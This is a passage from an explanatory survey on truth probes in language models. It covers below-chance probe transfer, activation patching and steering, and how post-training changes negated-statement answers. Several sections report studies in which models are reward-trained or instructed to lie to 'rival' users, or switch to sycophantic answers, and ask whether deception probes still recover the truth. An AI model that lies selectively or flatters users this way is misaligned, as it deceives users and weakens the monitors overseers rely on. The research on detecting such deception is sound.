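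Either route could produce separate codes for different positions. If the codes are separate, a probe trained at either position should work there but not at the other. A single probe trained on both positions could still do well, as in the example where two perpendicular directions gave an AUROC of 0.93.

These predictions can be tested on the small-talk conversations. If the last token encodes the truth of the earlier statement in its own way, a new probe trained there should work even though the transferred probe fails. If the model copies or recomputes the information only when later text requires it, the new probe should also fail, but both probes should work when the conversation ends with a question about lies.

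## What it means when a transferred probe scores below chance

Transferred probes sometimes do worse than guessing, as they did on negated statements in early layers and on some topics after long conversations. A probe that scores far below chance would do well with its sign reversed, so the activations must contain something closely related to truth, though it is hard to say what.

Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can score close to 0 while the truth is still easy to decode. The paper cites two 2026 studies in which deception probes had AUROCs of about 0.37, one after reinforcement learning and one with models prompted to deceive. Such scores alone don't show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

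### Shifted cutoffs and random directions

When a transferred probe's accuracy is below chance, the cutoff may be the cause. Suppose 20% of the test statements are true and a shift in the average activation puts all the probe's outputs above the cutoff. The probe then labels every statement true and is right 20% of the time, even if it ranks the statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

With equal numbers of true and false statements, a shifted cutoff alone can't explain a very low accuracy. In Garg's comparison, the probe that got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong must have had an AUROC of at most 0.14, whatever its cutoff, so its ranking was reversed.

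A low AUROC can also arise by chance, because a random direction is rarely at an exact right angle to the difference between the classes. Suppose the activations vary in 50 dimensions with equal noise, and the class averages are six standard deviations apart. The cosine between a random direction and the class difference is then typically about 0.14 in size. If it is −0.14, the AUROC is:

Φ( −0.14 × 6 / √2 ) = 0.28

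A transferred probe's below-chance score needs to be compared with the scores of random directions before it is explained. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a transferred probe had AUROCs of 0.22 in layer 8 and 0.18 in layer 11. Both were significantly below 0.5 but within the range that random directions produced. About one random direction in six would score even lower. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) measures the range of random scores with ten million random probes, giving each the sign that works better on the training data.

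### Reversed axes and features that flip

If a probe trained in condition A reliably scores below chance in condition B, one explanation is that the same direction separates true from false in both conditions but with opposite signs (a reversed axis). Another is that the probe mostly detects a feature other than truth, which correlates with truth in A and with falsehood in B.

The early-layer reversal on negated statements fits the second explanation, because those probes apparently detected whether the city and country match. In plots by Marks and Tegmark, true and false statements also separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in Llama-2-13B. In Llama-2-70B, they separate along a common direction.

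Training one probe on both conditions can reveal whether the activations also contain a direction that works in both. The table uses two components with equal noise of standard deviation 1. The first keeps its relation to truth and the second reverses it:

| Case | True minus false in A | True minus false in B | New probe in either condition | Probe from A, tested in B | One probe trained on both |
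|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a reversing component | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| A stable component as well | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

In the first case, the two conditions cancel out, so the joint probe learns nothing. In the second, it learns to ignore the reversing component.

In the first case, the model may represent truth with opposite signs in A and B, or it may represent some other feature whose relation to truth changes between them. The activations are the same either way, so choosing between these descriptions depends on whether anyone can name a plausible feature.

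In Jayabahu's experiment with Gemma-2-9B, such a feature is easy to name. The prompts give two quantities, such as the lengths of queues P and Q, and a rule that sets a bit to 1 if P is longer. Jayabahu trained probes for the bit on these prompts and tested them on prompts with the opposite rule. The probes had an AUROC of 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, although new probes trained under the opposite rule scored 1.000. A probe trained on both rules was near chance at layer 16 (0.53).

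These results match the first case, so the probes had presumably learned which queue was longer. By layer 28, a probe trained under one rule scored 0.94 under the other, so the activations there apparently contained the bit itself in a form common to both rules.

### An ally, a rival and a label with two meanings

A label can also have two meanings that agree on every training example. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so the bit can't be read from the letter alone.

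| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained to predict one has the same weights as a probe trained to predict the other. Testing on more ally trials cannot show which of the two the probe reads.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Draw one rival trial with bit 1 and one with bit 0 at random, and call their scores s₁ and s₀. Counting ties as one half:

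AUROC for the bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1, whatever the model computes, so 0.006 for the truth is the same result as 0.994 for the prescribed answer. To separate the truth from the prescribed answer, Jayabahu also trained probes on ally and rival trials together, always using the secret bit as the label.

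Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied in every rival trial tested. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both roles scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

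The reversal happens late in the network. Probes trained on both roles reached 1.000 by layer 4 of 42 and stayed there. In one run, the ally-trained probe dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. In the other two runs, the ally-trained probes still worked at layer 16 and had begun to decline by layer 24, scoring 0.866 and 0.853.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* had found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make certain errors when it mentions Bob. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe matches Alice's answers, and 0 means it matches Bob's. When the model answered as Bob, probes from middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those from later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

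### The models that did not reverse

Not every ally-trained probe in Jayabahu's game reversed. The table gives final-layer AUROCs for the secret bit on rival trials:

| Model | Share of rivals it lied to | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with a larger step size and batch | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
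| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows gave every rival the same answer instead of learning to lie selectively. That answer was false about half the time because the bit is random. In these models, a probe that reads the prescribed answer would score below 0.5, and one that reads the model's own answer would score about 0.5. The actual scores of 0.815 and 0.969 suggest that these probes mostly read the secret bit. The same ambiguous labels can therefore produce a truth probe in one model and an answer probe in another.

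In models that always play the game correctly, the prescribed answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a reversed probe could be detecting either. The random letters rule out a probe that detects only which letter comes next, but not one that detects whether the model is about to answer 0 or 1.

Whether a model was trained or instructed to lie does not seem to explain the below-chance scores. In a simpler version of the game without letters, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B but at least 0.985 on the same model when instructed to lie. This gap might suggest that reward training had taught the model to hide the truth, but the instructed model lied to only 73.5% of rivals. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs from other model families in which both versions always lied to rivals and never to allies, and the probe scored 0.000 on both models in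 every pair.

In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-trained and jointly trained probes had a cosine of about 0.55 at layer 32, whereas probes that read one axis in opposite directions would have a cosine near −1. This favours the second case in the earlier example, in which a stable truth signal exists alongside one that reverses. One direction therefore probably works for both roles, but the records don't include the joint probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so this isn't confirmed.

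### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu's second experiment shows that a reversal can depend on which probe the researcher fits. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged throughout, and 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and applied it without retraining to the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also trained a new probe for each of those 14 wordings, using that wording's ally trials.

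The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. The frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. The gap was largest with the most forceful wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials under that wording.

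A likely reason for the spread is that many directions separate the ally trials perfectly, and small changes in the activations affect which one the fitting procedure selects. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread, because the model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate under two wordings (80.3% and 80.5%), while the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Each row of a transfer matrix applies one frozen probe to activations from different sites, so any change in score along the row must come from the activations. Each cell on the diagonal uses a newly fitted probe, so a change along the diagonal can come from the activations or from the fit. Cells in the same column apply different probes to the same activations, as with the probes that scored 0.080 and 0.986. If one row's probe is reversed at some site and the next row's isn't, the two training sites may still encode truth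 in the same way.

The diagonal doesn't reveal the problem if the training and test items are of the same kind. Both of Jayabahu's probes, for example, were perfect on held-out ally trials. A researcher could expose the problem by recomputing the matrix on test items for which the possible meanings of the label give different answers. Refitting each row on several subsets of the training data would also show whether a reversal is an accident of the fit.

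A frozen probe is sometimes the worse measure because it can miss information that a new probe decodes easily. Jayabahu took a jointly trained probe from the game in which the prompt states the bit and applied it to prompts where the model must work it out, as with the queues. The frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 at layer 32 in the reward-trained Gemma model, while new probes had reached 1.000 by layer 24.

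### What the game leaves open

The most serious limitation of the main result is that the prompt contains the secret bit, so a probe could score 1.000 by reading a copy of it. This is plausible because the bit is decodable as early as layer 4. The queue prompts provide a partial check because they don't contain the bit. On these prompts, probes trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so they can't simply have read a copied token.

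But the model played this version badly. It told the truth to only 73% of allies and lied to 55% of rivals, and the ally-trained probe scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Three attempts to use reward training to teach the game with queue-style prompts failed. The study therefore has no example in which a model lied reliably about a fact it had to work out and the probe scored near zero.

Probes trained on both roles also had about 700 examples, while those trained only on allies had about 350. More ally trials would have had the same ambiguous labels, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the improvement, but Jayabahu didn't test equal amounts. Training on both roles also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

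The experiments show that the true bit can be recovered from a lying model. They don't establish that the model represents the bit as true or uses the direction the joint probe found. Nor do they show that ambiguous labels caused the scores of about 0.37 in the other studies, which used different tasks and labels.

### When a true statement counts as a lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports below-chance transfer between datasets instead of between roles. The researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts within a story, such as Frodo carrying the ring) and ethical. They added two datasets about lying:

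- **Sycophantic lying:** Llama-3.3-70B first answered science and maths questions. It then saw them again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, this counted as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lying:** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements are then what the user expects, and true ones count as lies.

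The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation over the response at layer 33. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, and the probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to each other's datasets. On the two lying datasets, their AUROC was about 0.55. Of the probes trained on the lying datasets, the sycophancy probe was near chance on the five kinds of truth, and the expectation-inverted probe was below chance, at about 0.28.

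The score of 0.28 partly reflects how the researchers defined the label. In the expectation-inverted data, the "honest" statements are the false ones, so a probe that had learned literal truth from these data would score close to 0 on ordinary facts. A probe that had learned whether a statement fits the user's expectations might score close to 1. With its sign reversed, the actual probe would rank ordinary statements by literal truth with an AUROC of 0.72, so it had learned something related to literal truth, but not only that.

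A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. This rules out a single axis that reverses in the expectation-inverted data, because the ordinary and inverted labels would then have cancelled out. The joint probe also can't be detecting literal truth alone, because it ranks false statements above true ones in the inverted data. It may detect something broader, such as whether a statement meets the user's expectations, or it may combine several directions that each work for some of the datasets.

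The researchers conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider trading scenario. After they removed the shared directions, new probes trained on single domains still worked well in their own domain but were near chance in the others. This supports the existence of specific directions, but it doesn't settle whether the general ones represent a single concept of truth, because a direction trained on every domain can be a mixture.

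On sycophantic lying, the transferred probes were near chance, not reversed. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the post-trained versions. A new probe could still detect sycophantic lying in the post-trained 70B model, so post-training seems to have changed how the model encodes this information instead of removing it.

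### A similarity measure that predicts reversal

To explain which probes transfer, the researchers compared each transferred probe with one trained on the test dataset. They used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the cosine by the covariance of the test data. This similarity predicted the transfer AUROC almost perfectly.

In their later paper, Ying and colleagues proved why the relation is so close. Let s be the distance between the two class averages along the transferred probe, in standard deviations, with a minus sign if the order is reversed. The AUROC is then Φ(s / √2). For classes of equal size that the best probe can separate very well, the similarity is:

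similarity ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

The AUROC and the similarity follow similar S-shaped curves as s increases, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the similarity is 0, so a negative similarity means an AUROC below 0.5. For example, an AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to an s of −0.82 and a similarity of about −0.38. Ying and colleagues found the same relation in three models, at several layers, and for tasks unrelated to truth. A linear fit explained at least 93% of the variation in every case.

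Users can't tell from this measure in advance whether a probe will reverse on a new kind of text, because computing it requires labelled examples of that text. The measure also doesn't show what the probes read. The similarity between an ally-trained probe and a truth probe for rival trials would be negative whether the ally-trained probe reads the prescribed answer, the model's own answer or a reversed representation of the truth.

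## Evidence from interventions on which positions the model uses

Information that can be decoded from a model's activations may not affect its answer, so researchers also change activations at particular positions and layers and check whether the answer changes.

### The Chicago and Toronto prompts

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where to place their probes. Their prompt first shows Llama-2-13B a true statement labelled TRUE and a false one labelled FALSE. It ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt has "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. The test has three steps:

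1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the activation at every site.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one from the same site.
3. Let the model finish its computation and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). Repeat for every site.

The replacement had a strong effect in three places. The first is the city name, where the activations probably hold which city it is. The second is the end of the prompt, where they hold the answer, because when Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to them, the most probable tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE". The third is the last word of the statement and its full stop, up to layer 15. Marks and Tegmark infer that the model stores the statement's truth there, because these positions come at the end of the statement and affect the model's answer.

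This patch alone can't establish that, because it carries over every difference between the two runs at that site, including any information about the city. If the full stop held only a copy of "Toronto", later layers could compare it with "Canada" and the model could still answer TRUE.

The smaller Llama-2-7B also gathered information about the statement at the full stop. Llama-2-70B, the largest of the three models, did so for city statements but not for statements about what Spanish words mean.

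### Pushing activations along the truth direction

A second experiment is better evidence that the end of the statement holds truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one kind of statement and used their directions to change the model's verdict on Spanish translations. They added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled each push so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the size of the effect is:

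effect = (D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means that the push did nothing, and 1 means that the model became as confident in false statements as it normally is in true ones. For example, if D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, an effect of 0.77 raises the false ones to 0.32. Each cell gives the effect of pushing from false to true, followed by the effect of pushing from true to false:

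| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
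| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which copying a city name could not do. The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference-in-means direction had a much larger effect on the verdicts. Marks and Tegmark conclude that this direction is more involved in producing the answer.

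Part of this gap may come from the size of the push. If φ is the angle between a probe's direction and the difference Δ between the class averages, the scaling rule gives:

length of push = ‖Δ‖ × cos φ

For the difference in means, φ is zero and the push is as long as Δ. For a logistic regression probe at 60° to Δ, the push is half as long and covers only a quarter of the distance between the averages.

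The probes in the last row learned to tell probable from improbable text that makes no factual claim, and they classify true and false statements poorly. Yet pushing activations along their difference in means made the model treat false translations as true about as well as most truth directions did. Truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation data, so a push towards "probable" could also change the model's verdict, and a successful intervention does not by itself show that the direction represents truth. Negated translations would allow a sharper test, because the correlation there is −0.89, so the two explanations predict opposite effects.

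In the 70B model, the pushes worked on the same translations for which patching had shown no gathering of information at the full stop. These results are compatible, since the pushed sites may have included the last word as well. Still, later layers may respond to a signal that researchers add at a position where it doesn't normally occur.

### Information gathered at punctuation

Marks and Tegmark note that earlier work had already found information about a clause collecting at punctuation. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) call this summarization in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and had the model predict whether one of the characters feels excited or nervous about an invitation.

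The researchers then patched in activations from stories with the opposite preferences. They held all attention weights at their original values so that the model couldn't stop attending to the commas. Patching the whole phrase, as in "John hates parties,", reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the words that express the feeling.

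Patching punctuation had a larger effect, relative to patching phrases, when the model had to look further back. With no extra text after each phrase, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15. If models store truth in the same way, this might help explain why probes failed at the end of small talk that followed a lie. The information could have stayed at the lie's punctuation until a closing question made the model retrieve it.

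Tigges and colleagues found the same behaviour in real film reviews, using only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect.

Later work suggests that reliance on punctuation varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set selected activations to zero. They called punctuation necessary at a layer if zeroing it ruined the answers, and sufficient if the model could still answer correctly with everything else zeroed. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

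Even the GPT-2 result needs care, because much of it comes from the question mark, the last token of the prompt. If the model forms its answer at the last token, its late layers will depend on little else, whatever that token is. In a more specific test, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a second prompt, then asked about the second prompt's facts. DeepSeek gave the second prompt's answer about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. Swapping the activations at the sentence's words lost much of its effect at the same layer, as if the information had just moved to the full stop. The full-stop swap had little effect on Gemma.

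*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and function words from prompts lowers scores on knowledge tests and long-text tests. This is weaker evidence that models store information at these tokens, since deleting them also makes the text harder to parse.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

Probes can predict answer correctness both at the end of the question and at the exact answer tokens. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where the signal after the answer comes from. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, on four question-answering datasets. Their logistic regression probes classified each answer as factual or hallucinated.

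Their main method is attention knockout. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the important tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". For a probe at layer k, the researchers blocked all later positions from attending to these tokens:

a(i, j) = 0 for every important question token j, every later position i, and layers 1 to k

They then called an answer question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. The probe's output changed a lot for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect on either group.

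Two further tests by Luo and colleagues gave matching results. In the first, they replaced the important tokens in correctly answered questions with those of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's predictions flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for the others. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored answers and stayed about the same for the others.

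Question-anchored answers were more often correct and more often about well-known people and places than answer-anchored ones, which tended to involve rare facts. A second probe could predict an answer's group from the unmodified activations, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 across the three models in the main results. Luo and colleagues conclude that models rely on the link between question and answer when they know the fact, and on patterns in the answer itself when they don't.

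### What the grouping builds in

Sorting answers by whether the prediction flips guarantees part of this result, because it splits even a continuous range of effects into two groups, with larger changes in the flipped group. An answer that starts near the probe's cutoff also flips more easily than one with an extreme score, even if both lose the same amount of information.

A more serious problem arises if the knockout pushes all the scores the same way. Suppose there are 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and the probe classifies 80% of each correctly. If blocking the question makes the probe call every answer hallucinated, the flipped group consists of the answers that it originally called factual:

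| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Prediction stays the same | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The "question-anchored" answers would be far more accurate, and probably about better-known facts, even if the model had only one signal. Membership in this group would be easy to predict from the activations because it would match the probe's original label. Replacing or removing the question would also flip the same answers if it pushed the scores in the same direction. Comparing only answers that the probe originally gave the same label would test this single-signal explanation. Using only correct answers, as in the token replacement, isn't enough because the probe may have labeled some of them as hallucinated.

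Luo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the grouping. They calculated how sensitive the probe's loss L is to each attention weight a from the question, and found two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. But the loss is cross-entropy, so for a probe that gives probability p to an answer with label z (0 or 1):

sensitivity = |a × ∂L/∂a| = |a × (p − z) × ∂score/∂a|

When the probe is confident and right, p − z is close to zero, so the sensitivity is too, even if the score depends heavily on the question. The two peaks could therefore partly separate easy answers from hard ones.

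Answers often repeat information from the question, which also complicates the answer-only test. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "Columbia" comes with a remark about the South Carolina State House. A probe at the last token can then detect whether the capital matches the state, even though the question is absent.

The split has some practical value, whatever its cause. Luo and colleagues trained a probe for each group and weighted the probes by the predicted group. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and from 0.70 to 0.75 on questions from Google searches. Combining two ordinary probes in the same way raised it only to 0.79 and 0.71.

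All these experiments measure changes in the probe's prediction, not in the model's output. They can show where the probe's information comes from, but not that the model uses it to generate an answer.

### Negated statements before and after post-training

Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* compares probes with the model's own answers. Part of the study asks six base models and their post-trained versions whether negated city statements are true. The score for an answer is log P(True) − log P(False), averaged over both orders of the two options. The probes read the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network. Laubrock reports separations in standard deviations, which the table converts to AUROC:

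| Model | Probe, base and final | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.52 | – | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

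Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. It corrected the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, while the probes performed at their maximum throughout. The base versions of both models answered "False" almost every time, but a shifted cutoff can't explain an AUROC of 0.27, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. The results for the Gemma base models are less certain because these models gave the words "True" and "False" little probability.

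Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of negated statements but that several did not use it when answering. Perfect probe scores don't quite establish that the models represented it. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a probe can reach 1.00 just by detecting whether the city and country match and reversing the sign.

A probe trained on affirmative statements had AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.16 on negated ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 and 0.98. The base models' answers may therefore have followed the match, as early-layer probes do, although Laubrock didn't test this statement by statement. Training one probe on both affirmative and negated statements would show whether the base models represented truth in a form that works for both.

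### Exchanging layers and activations between checkpoints

Laubrock looked for the repair by combining checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training. In model stitching, the first layers come from one checkpoint and the rest from another. This can work because both versions developed from the same weights. The table shows the AUROC of the answers on 300 pairs of statements:

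| Lower layers | Upper layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 from the base model | None | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| First 16 from the base model | Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| First 12 from the base model | Fine-tuned | – | 0.83 |
| First 8 from the base model | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | All 32 fine-tuned | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The repair remained intact when the first eight layers came from the base model but disappeared when the first 16 did, so the weights that matter most are in layers 9 to 16. In the opposite combination, with fine-tuned lower layers under the base model's upper layers, the first 12 layers of Apertus were enough for the full repair, and the first eight produced part of it.

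To find the positions involved, Laubrock patched activations from one checkpoint into the other while both read the same prompt. This differs from the Chicago test, where one model reads two prompts. The result is the share of the improvement that the patch carried over:

share = (separation after patching − separation before) / (separation of the other checkpoint − separation before)

In OLMo 2, for example, patching the statement's tokens at layer 12 raised the base model's separation from 0.34 to 2.59, compared with 3.09 for the fine-tuned model. The share is 2.25 / 2.75, or 82%. The shares at neighbouring layers show the repair moving through the prompt:

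| Activations patched into the OLMo 2 base model | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| All tokens after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, patching the statement had no effect, and patching the final position alone produced most of the repair (89% at layer 20). Across layers, the repair therefore came first from patching within the statement, then from patching the prompt for the answer, and finally from patching the last position, where the model answers.

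The base model's upper layers gave mostly correct answers once they received the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement. The OLMo 2 base model therefore seems to have lacked a usable representation of the negated statement, more than the ability to read one. The question came before the statement in these prompts, so it might have changed how the model encoded the statement. But when Laubrock put the statement first, so that its activations couldn't depend on the question, patching them at layer 12 still transferred 75% of the repair.

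In Apertus, by contrast, the statement tokens never carried more than 23% of the repair, while the tokens after the statement already carried 96% at layer 10. In the two Gemma models, the statement tokens carried at most 19% and 45%. The larger Gemma model also relied on the tokens before the statement, which carried 90% at layer 16 of 48. In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward.

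A patch at those later tokens includes all the information that earlier layers have already moved there from the statement. It therefore shows where the difference between checkpoints is at that layer, but not where the model computed it. Patching the statement at all layers up to a given depth would distinguish the two, but Laubrock did not run this test.

### Probe transfer at the text and at the final position

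Laubrock compared how well probes transfer between checkpoints at the text and at the final position, but only on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes transferred much better at the text. The loss at the final position grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations of separation in the upper third of the network.

Many of the text probes were at their maximum score, which could hide a change. Short chat messages are a better test because the probes scored below the maximum on them, and the largest loss was still only 0.16. The patching results partly agree with the probe results. In OLMo 2, the activations of the text did not carry the change in authorship judgments at any layer, but in Apertus they carried part of it in the lower half of the network.

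For truth, Laubrock saved activations only at the final position. Probes there usually lost some separation between checkpoints, but Laubrock did not run the same test at the statement's own tokens. The patching results for OLMo 2 suggest that post-training does change processing at those tokens, so it would be wrong to assume otherwise from the authorship results.

### What interventions add to a transfer matrix

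Results from OLMo 2 show why probe transfer can't replace interventions. On negated statements, upper-layer probes at the final token position transferred between the base and final models without loss, yet the AUROC of the model's answers rose from 0.71 in the base model to 0.99 in the final one. A transfer matrix could miss this change because its scores don't use the model's answers. Patching tests whether changing an activation changes the answer.

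One can also combine the two methods by patching only the part of an activation that a transferred probe reads. Let h be the activation at the colon in the Chicago prompt, h′ the one in the Toronto prompt, and w the direction of a probe trained at "Canada":

h_new = h + ((h′ − h) · w / ‖w‖²) × w

If this made the model answer TRUE, it would be evidence that the model uses information at the colon in the same direction as the "Canada" probe. Tigges and colleagues did this for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B, transferring directions from simple template sentences to real film reviews. The difference-in-means direction reversed 17% of the model's judgments, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 54% for a direction they had optimized for patching.

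### Where patching can mislead

Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. The Chicago and Toronto prompts share the word "Canada" and the request for a verdict, so the test can't reveal positions that matter because they hold information about the country or the request. A pair that changed the country instead of the city might highlight different sites. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that conclusions from patching also apply only to the kind of prompt tested.

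A model can use a site even if patching it has no effect. When researchers disrupt one component, another that is normally inactive may take over. The model may also keep copies of the information at both "Canada" and the full stop, so replacing one leaves the other intact. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers and found none that reliably restored the right answer. According to the study, the processing could be spread over many layers, or the test could have missed a local site.

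Patches can also have effects that would never occur in normal use, because later layers receive combinations of activations that did not occur in training. Laubrock's stitched models sometimes behaved unlike either of the models they combined. On one set of authorship judgments, a stitched Apertus model clearly ranked texts in reverse order, although the base model ranked them correctly and the fine-tuned model was near chance. Because of this risk, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks how far each patched activation lies from those the model normally produces.

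Pushing along a single direction has a similar weakness. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can make a direction falsely appear to carry a concept. As Laubrock explains, the push may change the output through a different pathway than the researchers intended. Comparing the direction with random ones helps, but they may be too weak a comparison, because the "probable text" direction succeeded in Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

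*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measurement also matters. Marks and Tegmark used the difference between two log probabilities, which is the same for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 as for 0.0002 and 0.0001. In the second case, the patch has probably just broken the model. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

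## How a truth direction forms in a one-layer model

Researchers can locate truth-related information in a large model but can't follow every step that produces it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a transformer small enough to analyse completely, with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part.

### Why predicting text can reward tracking truth

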